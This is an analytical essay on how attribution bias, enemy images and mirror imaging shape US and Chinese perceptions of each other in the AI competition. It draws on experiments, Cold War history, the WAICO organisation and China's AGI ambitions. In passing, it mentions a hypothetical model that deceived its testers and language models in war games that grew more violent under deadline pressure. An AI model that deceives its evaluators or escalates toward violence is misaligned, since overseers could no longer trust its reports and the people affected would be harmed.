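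Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested whether people who try to understand someone else's fears succeed. Half of the 839 Americans in the study rated how dangerous they found either climate change or illegal immigration on nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. The other half guessed how people concerned about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that concerned people plausibly gave, and compared the results with 500 sets of random answers.

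On average, the guesses were more accurate than chance, but only because of participants who themselves thought the issue was dangerous. Guesses by those who did not share the fear fell within the plausible range less often than random answers did. Their wrong guesses were still closer to the truth than random ones, which suggests that they were trying but had the wrong idea of the people they were imagining. Political party and ideology did not explain the difference. Thinking about the other people's emotions first did not help either, although scholars of diplomacy often recommend it.

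These participants were guessing about fellow citizens, with no conflict or secrets involved. The task is surely harder between China and the United States. A Chinese or American official who doesn't think AI can escape human control may not understand why anyone else would slow down out of fear that it will, and would then look for a more familiar motive, such as commercial advantage.

Prior beliefs also differ within each country. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, dispute the conventional view that Americans have agreed about China for about a decade. A perspective-taking exercise that makes one American official more conciliatory could make a colleague more hostile. Casler and Groves, in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, argue that seeing an issue from another country's perspective raises Americans' support for international agreements, but that party loyalty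 weakens the effect.

American attitudes have also changed since 2016. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, and Abbe suspects that Americans may now react more as the Chinese respondents did. By 2026, the share who viewed China favourably had risen to 27 percent, from 14 percent in 2023, although 71 percent still viewed it unfavourably. These figures alone don't show whether repeating the experiment would give the same results.

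Other remedies have done no better in this setting. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars expect to calm a security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the countries, nuclear weapons, and how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the perception of threat. But a short survey prompt is a weak test of Jervis's argument about distinguishability, because being asked to think about defensive weapons is very different from watching a rival build only defensive weapons for years.

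### Perspective taking as an amplifier

Abbe gives a more general account of why perspective taking helps rivals less than expected. Perspective taking means working out what another person sees, believes and wants. It does not require sympathy for that person, and a burglar, for example, does it well. People in a friendly relationship who take each other's perspective discover shared interests, while people in a competitive one notice threats and conflicting aims, so perspective taking amplifies whatever relationship already exists. Abbe describes the paradox that accurate judgment matters most in competition, when bias is also strongest.

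In a game about dividing money, students in Zhejiang, China, who took their partner's perspective sent more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive, because they expected an opponent to be less kind. In experiments by Jason Pierce and colleagues, people who took a competitor's perspective became more willing to lie to that competitor, apparently because they expected to be cheated. In a pooled analysis of negotiation studies, mostly with North American and European participants, perspective taking usually helped the person doing it, but it increased the two sides' combined gains only when both saw the task as a joint one.

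In one of the negotiation studies, Canadian participants played several rounds of a simulated arms race against an "enemy", each trying to do as well as possible for their own side. Players who were good at taking the other's perspective gained more for themselves. When both players in a pair were good at it, their combined results were better and the outcomes more peaceful. Empathy, in the sense of caring about how the opponent felt, was associated with losses for the individual and less peaceful outcomes for the pair.

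The Canadian result partly contradicts the pessimism of Kertzer and colleagues, possibly because the Canadians met face to face and could correct their guesses, whereas the Chinese and American survey respondents had only their beliefs to draw on. The two players also came from the same society and had no history of conflict. A more hopeful school of thought has long held that leaders need empathy to escape a security dilemma, but Baker (2019), in *The Empathic Foundations of Security Dilemma De-escalation*, concedes that the school's theorists have left the concept underdeveloped.

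How similar the other side seems can also affect what people assume it wants. Daniel Ames and colleagues asked Americans about military activity in the South China Sea. Participants said they wanted both sides to scale down, but generally believed that Chinese citizens wanted China to escalate. Those who felt they had something in common with Chinese people were more likely to assume that the Chinese shared their preference, while those who saw little in common relied on a stereotype of Chinese people as competitive and eager for dominance.

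In a separate study, American adults estimated Chinese students' values more accurately after thinking about what they had in common with a Chinese student. British and American students had exaggerated the difference in values, mainly by overestimating how collectivist Chinese students' values were. Emphasising similarity helped because the real values were close. It would mislead an official whose counterpart wants something different, and this is the danger of mirror imaging.

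Abbe advises analysts to replace some perspective taking (imagining the rival's view) with perspective seeking (looking for evidence of it). Under this approach, analysts write down what they expect the rival to do and change their minds when the expectation fails. This requires people who know the language, but few Americans speak Chinese, and travel between the two countries has declined since the Covid-19 pandemic. In AI, the relevant evidence would include what Chinese researchers and officials say to one another about losing control of a system.

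### Power and fear

Pomeroy argues that attribution bias matters more for the stronger country, even though it might seem to have less reason to worry about a rival's motives. The argument is that feeling powerful makes people see more threats. In psychological research on bosses and subordinates, subordinates study their boss carefully because the boss controls what happens to them, while a boss can get by on hunches and stereotypes. Powerful people also tend to become more suspicious of others. If leaders react in the same way to their country's power, those of a strong state will rely more on first impressions and prior beliefs and be more prone to the fundamental attribution error.

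In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. All of them read that the neighbour had a 10 percent chance of eventually using its nuclear weapons against them. Some led a country much more powerful than the neighbour, with a 90 percent chance of destroying the neighbour's nuclear sites in an attack. Others led a country of similar power, with a 10 percent chance of success. Participants leading the more powerful country rated the neighbour as more threatening, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, and were slightly more willing to attack. The effects were larger among participants who already believed that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

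A second experiment, with 1,434 American adults in May 2024, added a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbour. Participants in the powerful country were again more likely than those in the weak one to believe the neighbour had aggressive intentions. They were also more confident that they had judged the threat correctly, and their support for an attack was more than a point higher on a ten-point scale.

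The evidence on attacks is weaker than it looks because the powerful country had a far better chance of success, which gave its leaders a sound reason to favour a strike whatever they felt. The extra fear is harder to explain as a reasonable response, since the stated risk of being attacked was the same for everyone, but the effect was small. Earlier experiments by other researchers had also produced conflicting results. In one, participants whose country had the stronger military perceived less threat, and in another the military balance did not affect support for aggression.

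Pomeroy looked for the same pattern among influential people. In a 2020 Moscow survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, soldiers, legislators, journalists and business people, those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. Pomeroy also analysed 300 volumes of American diplomatic records from the Cold War, about 142 million words. The contexts in which words for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong hostility appeared were more like those of words for American strength than those of words for American weakness. Both findings are correlations, and causation could run the other way if officials who feel threatened reassure themselves by talking about their country's strength.

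Still, the findings cast some doubt on a common argument for winning the AI race, that a comfortable lead would let the United States relax and spend more on safety. A government that feels ahead may see new dangers in a rival it used to ignore. Pomeroy also suggests that leaders of rising states may feel more fear than leaders of declining ones, so China's progress may not make its leaders feel secure either.

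In the laboratory, the Preemptive Strike Game measures fear by what players do instead of what they say. Each of two players can leave the other alone or pay a small price to strike first, which costs the other player more and removes that player's chance to strike. Striking earns nothing, so the main reasons for it are fear of being hit and a wish to do harm. In 2017 psychologists published experiments using the game with American, Chinese and Japanese players. In one experiment, 127 American adults first watched real CNN interviews with experts who described the economic ties between the United States and China in more positive or more negative terms. The players struck mostly in self-defence. The positive interviews reduced strikes against Chinese opponents but not against Japanese ones, while the negative interviews made participants angrier about China's rise and more likely to strike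 at Chinese opponents.

In this game, a few minutes of television changed how Americans treated Chinese opponents, while Bell and Quek's prompt about trade had little effect. The interviews may have been more persuasive because an expert gave reasons in them. But the sample of 127 people was small, and the experiment does not show how long the change lasted.

### From survey answers to AI policy

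Most participants in these experiments were ordinary citizens or students, whereas officials and company executives make AI policy. This difference matters less than it might seem. Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists had exaggerated how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in their attitudes came from who belongs to the elite rather than from its expertise.

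Group discussion doesn't reliably correct the biases either. Kertzer and three colleagues ran three large experiments on tendencies that make people more hawkish, such as reading deliberate intent into what others do and undervaluing an offer because a rival made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and more diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones. A study of 2,685 conversations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 found that governments chose more aggressive policies as hawks came to dominate the debate, so a bias common among advisers can affect the president's decisions.

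Haste probably makes things worse. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer ran four studies, including an experiment with time pressure and an analysis of American officials' language during the Cold War. They found that people favour retaliation and the deterrence model when they rely on intuition, and diplomacy when they think carefully. People who believe that an AI race will be over in a few years may have less patience for careful thought, much as the language models in Payne's war games became more violent under a deadline.

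Public attitudes can also limit what leaders do. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested ways for a Chinese leader to justify concessions in a territorial dispute. Appeals to China's peaceful identity, the harm conflict would do to its development, and mediation by the United Nations all raised public approval. Backing down under American military threats lowered it, especially among nationalists. If the same is true of AI, American pressure might make it harder for Beijing to adopt a safety measure it would otherwise want. But a Chinese leader has more control than an American one over what the public hears, and AI may not stir the same feelings as territory.

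The experiments' subject matter makes them harder to apply to AI than their choice of participants does. They concerned disputed waters, nuclear programs, treaties and laboratory games, and in all of these people had to judge what another person or country might do to them. AI could also cause harm that nobody intends. A Chinese respondent who reads about a reported accident in an American laboratory has to judge whether it really was an accident, whether the Americans were careless, and whether a Chinese laboratory could have made the same mistake. The existing experiments are relevant to the first two judgments, which concern a rival's motives and character, but much less so to the third.

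A more direct test would describe the same event to American and Chinese respondents and change only the country where it happened. For example, a company might delay a powerful model after finding that it deceived its testers, and respondents would say why they thought the company delayed it. If they credited their own country's company with caution but suspected the rival's company of hiding a failure, attribution bias would extend to safety measures. Respondents could also estimate how likely a similar problem was in the other country's models. Some might distrust the rival's explanation and still conclude that their own country's systems needed checking.

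## Enemy images and how they absorb contrary evidence

Attribution bias distorts how people explain single acts. A government that keeps blaming a rival's acts on bad character will in time form a settled picture of that rival, called an enemy image, and can then use it to explain even acts that look friendly. Ghosn and Bayram (2025), in *The cost of dehumanization*, point out that an enemy image exaggerates the other group's faults and so confirms the virtue of one's own. People who hold one notice whatever fits it and tend to disregard the rest. Much of the early research dates from the Cold War, when psychologists could compare what Americans and Soviet citizens believed about each other.

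### Matching pictures in the Cold War

In the summer of 1960 Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist born in Moscow and fluent in Russian, travelled in the Soviet Union and talked to people in public places. His account of the trip, *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), reports that Soviet people saw the United States in much the same way as Americans saw the Soviet Union. People in each country believed that the other was the aggressor and that its government exploited and deceived its people, most of whom did not really support it. They also thought that the other government could not be trusted and that its policy verged on madness.

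Bronfenbrenner also describes American schoolchildren looking at photographs of a Russian road lined with young trees. When asked why the Russians had planted them, the children suggested it was to block the view of what lay beyond, or to give prisoners something to do. They thought American roads had trees for shade or to keep down the dust.

The Soviet evidence came from conversations, not a survey, and Soviet citizens in 1960 had reason to be careful about what they told an American. The resemblance also doesn't show that the two pictures were equally wrong. Soviet citizens could not vote their government out or buy a newspaper that opposed it, so the charge of deceiving the people was truer of the Soviet government. But people in very different circumstances had formed much the same picture of each other, which suggests that the American picture was not based entirely on facts about the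 Soviet Union.

The psychologist Ralph White looked for the same pattern in the two world wars and in Vietnam. In *Nobody Wanted War* (1968), he argued that each side saw its enemy as diabolical and itself as moral and virile. People who are convinced of their own goodness find it hard to believe that the enemy fears them, and people who want to look strong find any concession humiliating. White thought that such beliefs left people inattentive to inconvenient facts, unable to empathise with the enemy and overconfident about fighting it. All of his cases had ended in war, so they cannot show how common such thinking is between rivals that stay at peace.

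### Dulles and the Soviet Union

John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, is the best-known example of an official who kept his view of a rival despite evidence against it. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, reconstructed that view from 434 public documents, including speeches, press conferences and congressional testimony. Holsti identified 3,584 statements by Dulles about the Soviet Union and placed each on one of four scales. Most concerned whether Soviet policy was friendly or hostile. The rest concerned whether the Soviet Union was strong or weak, whether its policies were succeeding or failing, and whether the country in general was good or bad.

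Holsti then compared how the ratings changed over six-month periods. Dulles noticed changes in Soviet behaviour, but when he described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and its policies as failing. Both correlations were above 0.7, where 1 would mean that two ratings moved exactly together. The correlation between how friendly Dulles found Soviet policy and how good he thought the country was was close to zero. He seems to have concluded that the Soviets behaved better when they had to, which gave him no reason to think better of them.

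In May 1956, Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to industry's need for workers and told reporters that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

Holsti called this reasoning the inherent bad faith model. If observers attribute a rival's hostile acts to its nature and its friendly ones only to its difficulties, nothing the rival does can improve its reputation. Dulles also distrusted the source of the evidence. News of a change in Soviet intentions generally came from the Soviet government, and he thought that atheists could "hardly be expected to conform to an ideal so high" as truth. When he could not dismiss a report, he could still reinterpret it or look for news that suited him better. The political scientist Daniel Heradstveit later interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon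 and Syria and found that they also tended to blame an opponent's bad acts on its character, and did so more readily the more they disliked it.

Holsti's numbers are less conclusive than they look. Dulles's time in office gives only about a dozen six-month periods to compare. A secretary of state who needs money from Congress and unity among allies also has reasons to sound more hostile in public than in private. And Dulles may have been right, since weakness can make a state less aggressive. A few months after announcing the troop cut, the Soviet Union sent its army to crush an uprising in Hungary.

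Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* describes a less rigid Dulles. In this account, he and President Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but not until 1956, three years after Stalin's death began a period of enormous change there.

### Image theory and its tests

Holsti studied one man's view of one enemy, while the American political scientists Richard Cottam and Richard Herrmann asked why a government sees another country as an enemy rather than as an ally or a territory to exploit. In their image theory, this depends on three judgments: whether the other country's goals are a threat or an opportunity, how powerful it is, and how its culture compares with the observer's.

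In image theory, an enemy is a country that seems threatening, about as powerful as the observer and culturally comparable. If its goals seemed compatible, the same country would be an ally. A colony is weaker and supposedly less advanced, so the observer sees a chance to exploit it. A "degenerate" state also looks like an opportunity, because it may be strong but seems to lack the will to use its strength.

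Each image combines several beliefs, and an observer with evidence for one may fill in the rest from the image. Ghosn and Bayram quote Herrmann's description of an enemy's motives as "evil and unlimited". An enemy's leaders also appear to act as one, plan carefully and back down only when someone stands up to them, so the image leads naturally to the policy of the deterrence model. Image theory also implies that a rival can become an enemy simply by catching up. The American alarm at DeepSeek's models fits this, because the models were evidence of what Chinese companies could do but provided little evidence of China's intentions.

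In *Images in International Relations* (1997), Herrmann and colleagues tested whether the parts of an image go together in people's minds. Ghosn and Bayram cite this work as support for the idea that they do. *Images and policy preferences* (1997) reports an experiment on the effects of such images, using a simulated international conflict. Participants who were led to see the relationship as hostile formed worse attitudes towards their opponents and chose more confrontational policies.

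People can judge the same proposal differently depending on who they think made it. *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (Ross and Stillinger, 1991) describes an experiment from the last years of the Cold War in which researchers asked pedestrians in the San Francisco area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They told some that the plan came from President Reagan, some that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and some that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The plan was judged balanced or good for the United States by 90 percent of those told it was Reagan's, 80 percent of those told it was the analysts', and 44 percent of those told it was Gorbachev's.

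Some of that gap is reasonable. A government rarely proposes terms that would hurt it, so a plan's author is a clue to who would gain from it. The experiment can't show how large the gap should have been. But many people evidently judged the plan by its author, and anyone who does that will reject a rival's good offers as readily as its bad ones.

Ghosn and Bayram gave a nationally representative sample of Americans scenarios in which a politician called for cooperation with an adversary. In some scenarios, the politician had earlier described that adversary in dehumanising terms. The earlier language made people more likely to oppose cooperation, even when it would have served American security, and the effect was larger when the politician was a Republican. Leaders who use an enemy image to win support for an AI race may therefore have trouble winning support for an agreement later, even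 if their own view of the rival has changed.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a 13-point plan for governing AI at a conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the plan emphasised cooperation on AI safety, computing infrastructure and data standards, but the proposal for the organisation gave few administrative details. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Li warned delegates, many of them from developing nations, of an AI "monopoly".

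A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Eight more joined soon afterwards. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai. It is not part of the United Nations system, although its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter.

Three days before the signing, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, published a hostile assessment of the proposal. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call WAICO a "parallel-institution play". They expect it to rival the American and British institutes that test advanced models, and they think Beijing is using the language of cooperation to build a body in which it sets the rules. They argue that China is interested in AI agreements because it intends to cheat while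 law-abiding countries comply, and because it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down.

Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the article's discussion of WAICO, using ideas from one author's conversation with it. They edited and published the text, so the position is theirs, but the text is weaker evidence of how American analysts reason on their own.

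Chinese sources describe the same organisation as a response to inequality. Tsinghua CISS (2026), a research centre at Tsinghua University, emphasises that WAICO gives developing countries a stronger voice, and welcomes the 5,000 AI training places that China has promised them over five years. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. In a speech quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and Tsinghua is a Chinese public university, so their approval proves little. Guterres is more independent of Beijing, though as head of the United Nations he has his own reasons to favour bodies that many countries can join.

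Each side accuses the other of trying to control AI for its own benefit. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's comparison of the two countries' approaches to AI governance. The institute describes China's approach as open and inclusive, and says the American one relies on export controls and exclusive technology blocs. Such suspicion predates the organisation. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo cites Chinese officials who regarded earlier American policies as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth".

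Parts of Dodge and Hochberg's argument would be hard for any Chinese action to disprove. They write that China will join an AI agreement only as far as its leaders expect to gain from it, so joining could not count in China's favour. They also compare WAICO with President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, which offered other states nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful uses and, in their view, sometimes helped those states' weapons programs. They treat the American offer as a mistake and the Chinese one as insincere, probably in large part because of what they already believe about the two governments.

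They may still be right about China. They cite its record on trade agreements and an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used one of the company's AI tools against about 30 targets and broke into roughly four. Both are evidence about conduct, and would worry an observer with no enemy image. Their doubts about verification do not depend on China's character either, since any country's general-purpose models would be hard to inspect.

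A milder version of the suspicious reading is almost certainly correct. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) places the organisation within a Chinese vision of how the world should govern AI, which is influential abroad because Chinese models are popular there. An organisation can spread its host's influence and still be useful to its other members. The dispute is over the stronger claim that cooperation is only a cover and that China would ignore any rule that disadvantaged it.

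### Evidence that could separate the readings

Much of what China has done so far, such as hosting the headquarters, promising fairness and paying for training courses, is consistent both with seeking control and with wanting to help poorer countries and gain some goodwill. How WAICO makes decisions should be better evidence of China's aims, but SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported in August that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance.

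Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance that China wants WAICO mainly as an instrument of control. The analyst also thinks that China would have a 20 percent chance of accepting voting rules that let other members overrule it if it wants control, and a 60 percent chance if it wants cooperation. The analyst's estimate that China wants control should then fall to 57 percent if China accepts such rules, and rise to 89 percent if it insists on a veto.

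An analyst who assumes inherent bad faith would reason that a clever adversary would accept the same rules to look harmless. That analyst would put the probability of acceptance at 60 percent whether or not the rival was hostile, so the estimate would stay at 80 percent. These figures are invented, but no evidence can change an estimate of a rival's intentions if the analyst thinks that evidence is equally likely whatever the rival wants.

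Voting rules would not settle the matter alone, because members that depend on Chinese loans or technology might never use their votes. Stronger evidence would be WAICO adopting a safety standard that was expensive for Chinese companies and binding on them, or publishing an unflattering assessment of a Chinese model. The training courses would also be informative if they taught people to use and test systems from several countries, whereas preparing people only to buy Chinese products would support the suspicious reading. If WAICO proposed limits on advanced AI, observers could better judge Dodge and Hochberg's fear that China wants to slow the leader by checking whether the limits also applied to Chinese laboratories. Rules that bound only WAICO's members could not slow American companies while the United States stayed outside.

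### Images as summaries of experience

Many people who hold a hostile picture of a rival got it from watching that rival, and Dulles formed his picture of the Soviet Union at least partly this way. According to American Heritage's *Which Way America?* (1971), a profile drawn from his letters and the recollections of people who knew him, he hoped during the Second World War that the Soviets would cooperate after it. Like many Americans, he became suspicious largely after the Yalta conference of 1945, as those hopes failed. Some militant anti-Communists of the time accused him of taking the Soviet threat too lightly.

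In his 1968 article on misperception, Jervis objected that the spiral theorists who criticised enemy images had themselves assumed, with little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union was content with its position and merely afraid of the West. He also warned against applying findings about individuals to whole governments, and he did not think it irrational to interpret new information in light of old beliefs. Scientists do the same when they suspect a faulty instrument before giving up a theory that has worked well.

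The usual reply is that an image should be judged by how it changes with new evidence. Boulding made a similar point in *National images and international systems* (1959), arguing that governments act on their images of the world, true or not, but can revise them towards the truth. A well-founded image should be hard to change, so being slow to revise one does not by itself prove a closed mind. By this test, Ullrich describes Dulles as slow to respond to new evidence, while in Holsti's data he hardly responded at all.

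Ronald Reagan's image of the Soviet Union did change, though he did not need to think well of its government before he could negotiate with it. In 1983 he called the country an "evil empire". In 1987 he signed a treaty with Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of missiles, and in Moscow in 1988 he told reporters that the phrase had belonged to another era.

Favourable images need the same test. People who see a country as an ally tend to excuse its bad behaviour as the result of pressure, just as Dulles explained away Soviet good behaviour. A supporter of WAICO who would call a Chinese veto sensible for a young organisation, and majority voting proof of generosity, has also made their favourable view immune to evidence. WAICO's rules are still unsettled, so analysts on both sides could write down what they expect China to accept, as Abbe recommends, and which outcome would count against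 their view.

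## Mirror imaging: assuming the rival plans as we do

Officials who hold an enemy image think they know why a rival acts, but they must still guess what it will do next. When they know little about its plans, the easiest guess is that it will do what their own side would do in its place. Intelligence analysts call this mirror imaging, and the CIA veteran Richards Heuer gave the standard warning against it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, Heuer says a typical symptom is a sentence that starts with "if I were running the Indian Government".

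India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised American intelligence. Experts had assumed that the new government in Delhi would hold back for fear of American economic sanctions, although its leading party had campaigned on making India a nuclear-armed state. Reports of preparations for a test did not change the experts' minds. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, which found that analysts held on to their beliefs about the other side's strategy every time reports of preparations contradicted them.

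Specialist knowledge of a country helps analysts avoid mirror imaging. In 1977 American agencies found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they could think of no enemy against whom South Africa could use a bomb. South Africa went on to build six bombs. Heuer accepts that an analyst with no insight into another government's thinking may have nothing but mirror imaging to go on, but it is a mistake to put much confidence in the result.

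### The same plan for worse reasons

An analyst can believe that a rival is wicked and still assume that it plans as the analyst's own side does, because an enemy image is mainly about motives and mirror imaging is mainly about plans. An American official might think that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI will dominate the rest, and assume that Chinese leaders have reached the same conclusion and are racing too. The same official might believe that America is racing to protect free societies and China to rule over others. An enemy image can even make mirror imaging easier, because an official who sees the enemy as cunning and calculating may assume that it has noticed whatever seems obvious in Washington.

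Mirror imaging is also selective. American laboratories employ people who worry about losing control of AI and who sometimes get a model delayed. An analyst who applied mirror imaging consistently would expect Chinese laboratories to employ such people too. An analyst who also holds an enemy image will tend to assume that Chinese laboratories share the Americans' ambition but not their worry about losing control.

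Mirror imaging can lead officials to treat their own country's racing as evidence that the rival is racing too, and so as a reason to continue. With the payoffs used earlier, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. An official who infers Chinese plans from American ones will put that probability close to zero as soon as American companies start racing, whatever China is doing.

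### Is China racing to artificial general intelligence?

The leading American laboratories want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Many Americans assume that China is racing to build it too, and some companies have commercial reasons to promote that idea.

*China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) recounts an exchange at a Washington think tank's event on the AI competition. Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the competition had not already destabilised relations more. "If I were Xi Jinping", Krejsa said, even a tenuous American lead would be nearly intolerable. Heuer warned against this phrase, but Krejsa used it well, asking why China was not behaving as the assumption predicted instead of explaining the surprise away.

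One answer is that the Chinese government wants something else from AI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the race story powerful but misleading, and contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals. *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of Chinese industrial policy from chips to applications, found that Beijing hopes to lead the world in AI by 2030. DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI first, but Chan and colleagues do not think that officials are.

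The spending and the products fit this answer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) reports that four American technology giants announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, much of it in the hope of reaching AGI. Chinese developers compete more on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. American chip controls and smaller budgets leave them little choice, but they also follow state policy. The government's "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, education and health care, among other fields. In *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), the journalist Jim VandeHei gives Beijing's target as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030, and connects its interest in robots with an old population that has shrunk for four years in a row.

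Some official American analysts have noticed the difference. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how AI in Chinese factories generates industrial data that can then improve the AI. Open models need less computing power to deploy, so chip controls may do little to interrupt this cycle.

China could also be racing to AGI. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that Beijing regards advanced research and wide use as the two main parts of one strategy, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, cites an institute for general AI that the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed in 2020, and city measures in 2023 that called for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In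 April 2025, Shanghai launched a program covering several subfields of AGI. The same month, Xi Jinping urged the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to win the advantage in AI.

Some of Johnson's evidence depends on translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, a much more modest goal. Johnson traces the goal of AGI to a 2017 government plan, but Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks readers could safely take the term to mean general-purpose AI at that time. Johnson also cites as evidence a contest for "general AI" applications in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies, which is weak evidence of a race to match the human mind. Xi did not use the term in the 2018 speech that Johnson interprets as presupposing AGI.

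The ambiguity was harder to maintain by March 2026, because the government's new Five-Year Plan listed general-purpose large models separately from AGI and called for exploring ways to develop AGI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), Qian takes this as a real change but describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced it will transform everything. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and the government's agenda for the year still prioritized putting AI to use.

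China's armed forces show a similar mixture. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that the army stresses integrating AI into its operations. But according to *PLA Daily Translation* (2026), the army's newspaper gave a full page in January 2025 to an article on how AGI would change war. The article is evidence that officers are thinking about AGI, but it doesn't show that the army has a program to build it.

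### Different roads to AGI

Researchers in the two countries also tend to mean different things by AGI. The leading American laboratories favour the theory of recursive self-improvement, in which AI gets good enough at programming and research to build a better AI, which builds a better one still, and progress accelerates. If that is right, whoever starts the process first may win, and Chinese robots and phone apps are irrelevant to the outcome.

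Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to need a body. In the version Qian reconstructs from interviews and speeches, a model first learns to handle images and sound as well as language. It then learns to predict how the physical world will respond to an action. A robot carries out the action, and the result goes back into training. Each round takes much longer than a round of programming, so this route would be slower. But it favours a country with many factories and few advanced chips, and Qian suspects that the shortage of chips made the theory more attractive. Americans may likewise find their own theory more attractive because it favours a country with plenty of chips and less manufacturing.

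Chinese companies are nonetheless doing much of what American ones do. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that fed records of its own work back into training and discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, and the institute described its research in terms of the government's adoption targets. An American analyst who expected Chinese engineers to describe such work the way Californians do would have missed it. Qian doubts that either organization was hiding anything, since automating programming is useful to any software company, whatever its managers believe about AGI.

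More recently the vocabulary has begun to converge. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a November survey of the Chinese debate, reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". It also suggests that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though the article did not call for a slowdown and may not represent a change of policy.

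The American assumption is therefore right about several Chinese companies but, on the public evidence, wrong about the government's priorities. Some doubt remains, because a secret state program would not appear in a Five-Year Plan. Priorities can also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces earlier swings between growth and control. And a government that prioritizes adoption may still leave dangerous research to companies rather than hold it back.

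### AlphaGo in Chinese eyes

Chinese observers make assumptions about the United States too. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The following year it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China. The American government had no part in AlphaGo, which the security website Lawfare credited to a team at Google DeepMind, a London-based laboratory owned by Google's parent company.

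The Chinese army still took AlphaGo seriously. Wenquan Xiao's doctoral thesis at Columbia University, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), analysed more than 11,000 Chinese military publications using the synthetic control method. This method combines comparison cases that followed the same trend before an event to estimate what would have happened without it. After AlphaGo, the army published significantly more about AI than the estimate implied. Xiao also writes, in a passage quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power and saw private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities".

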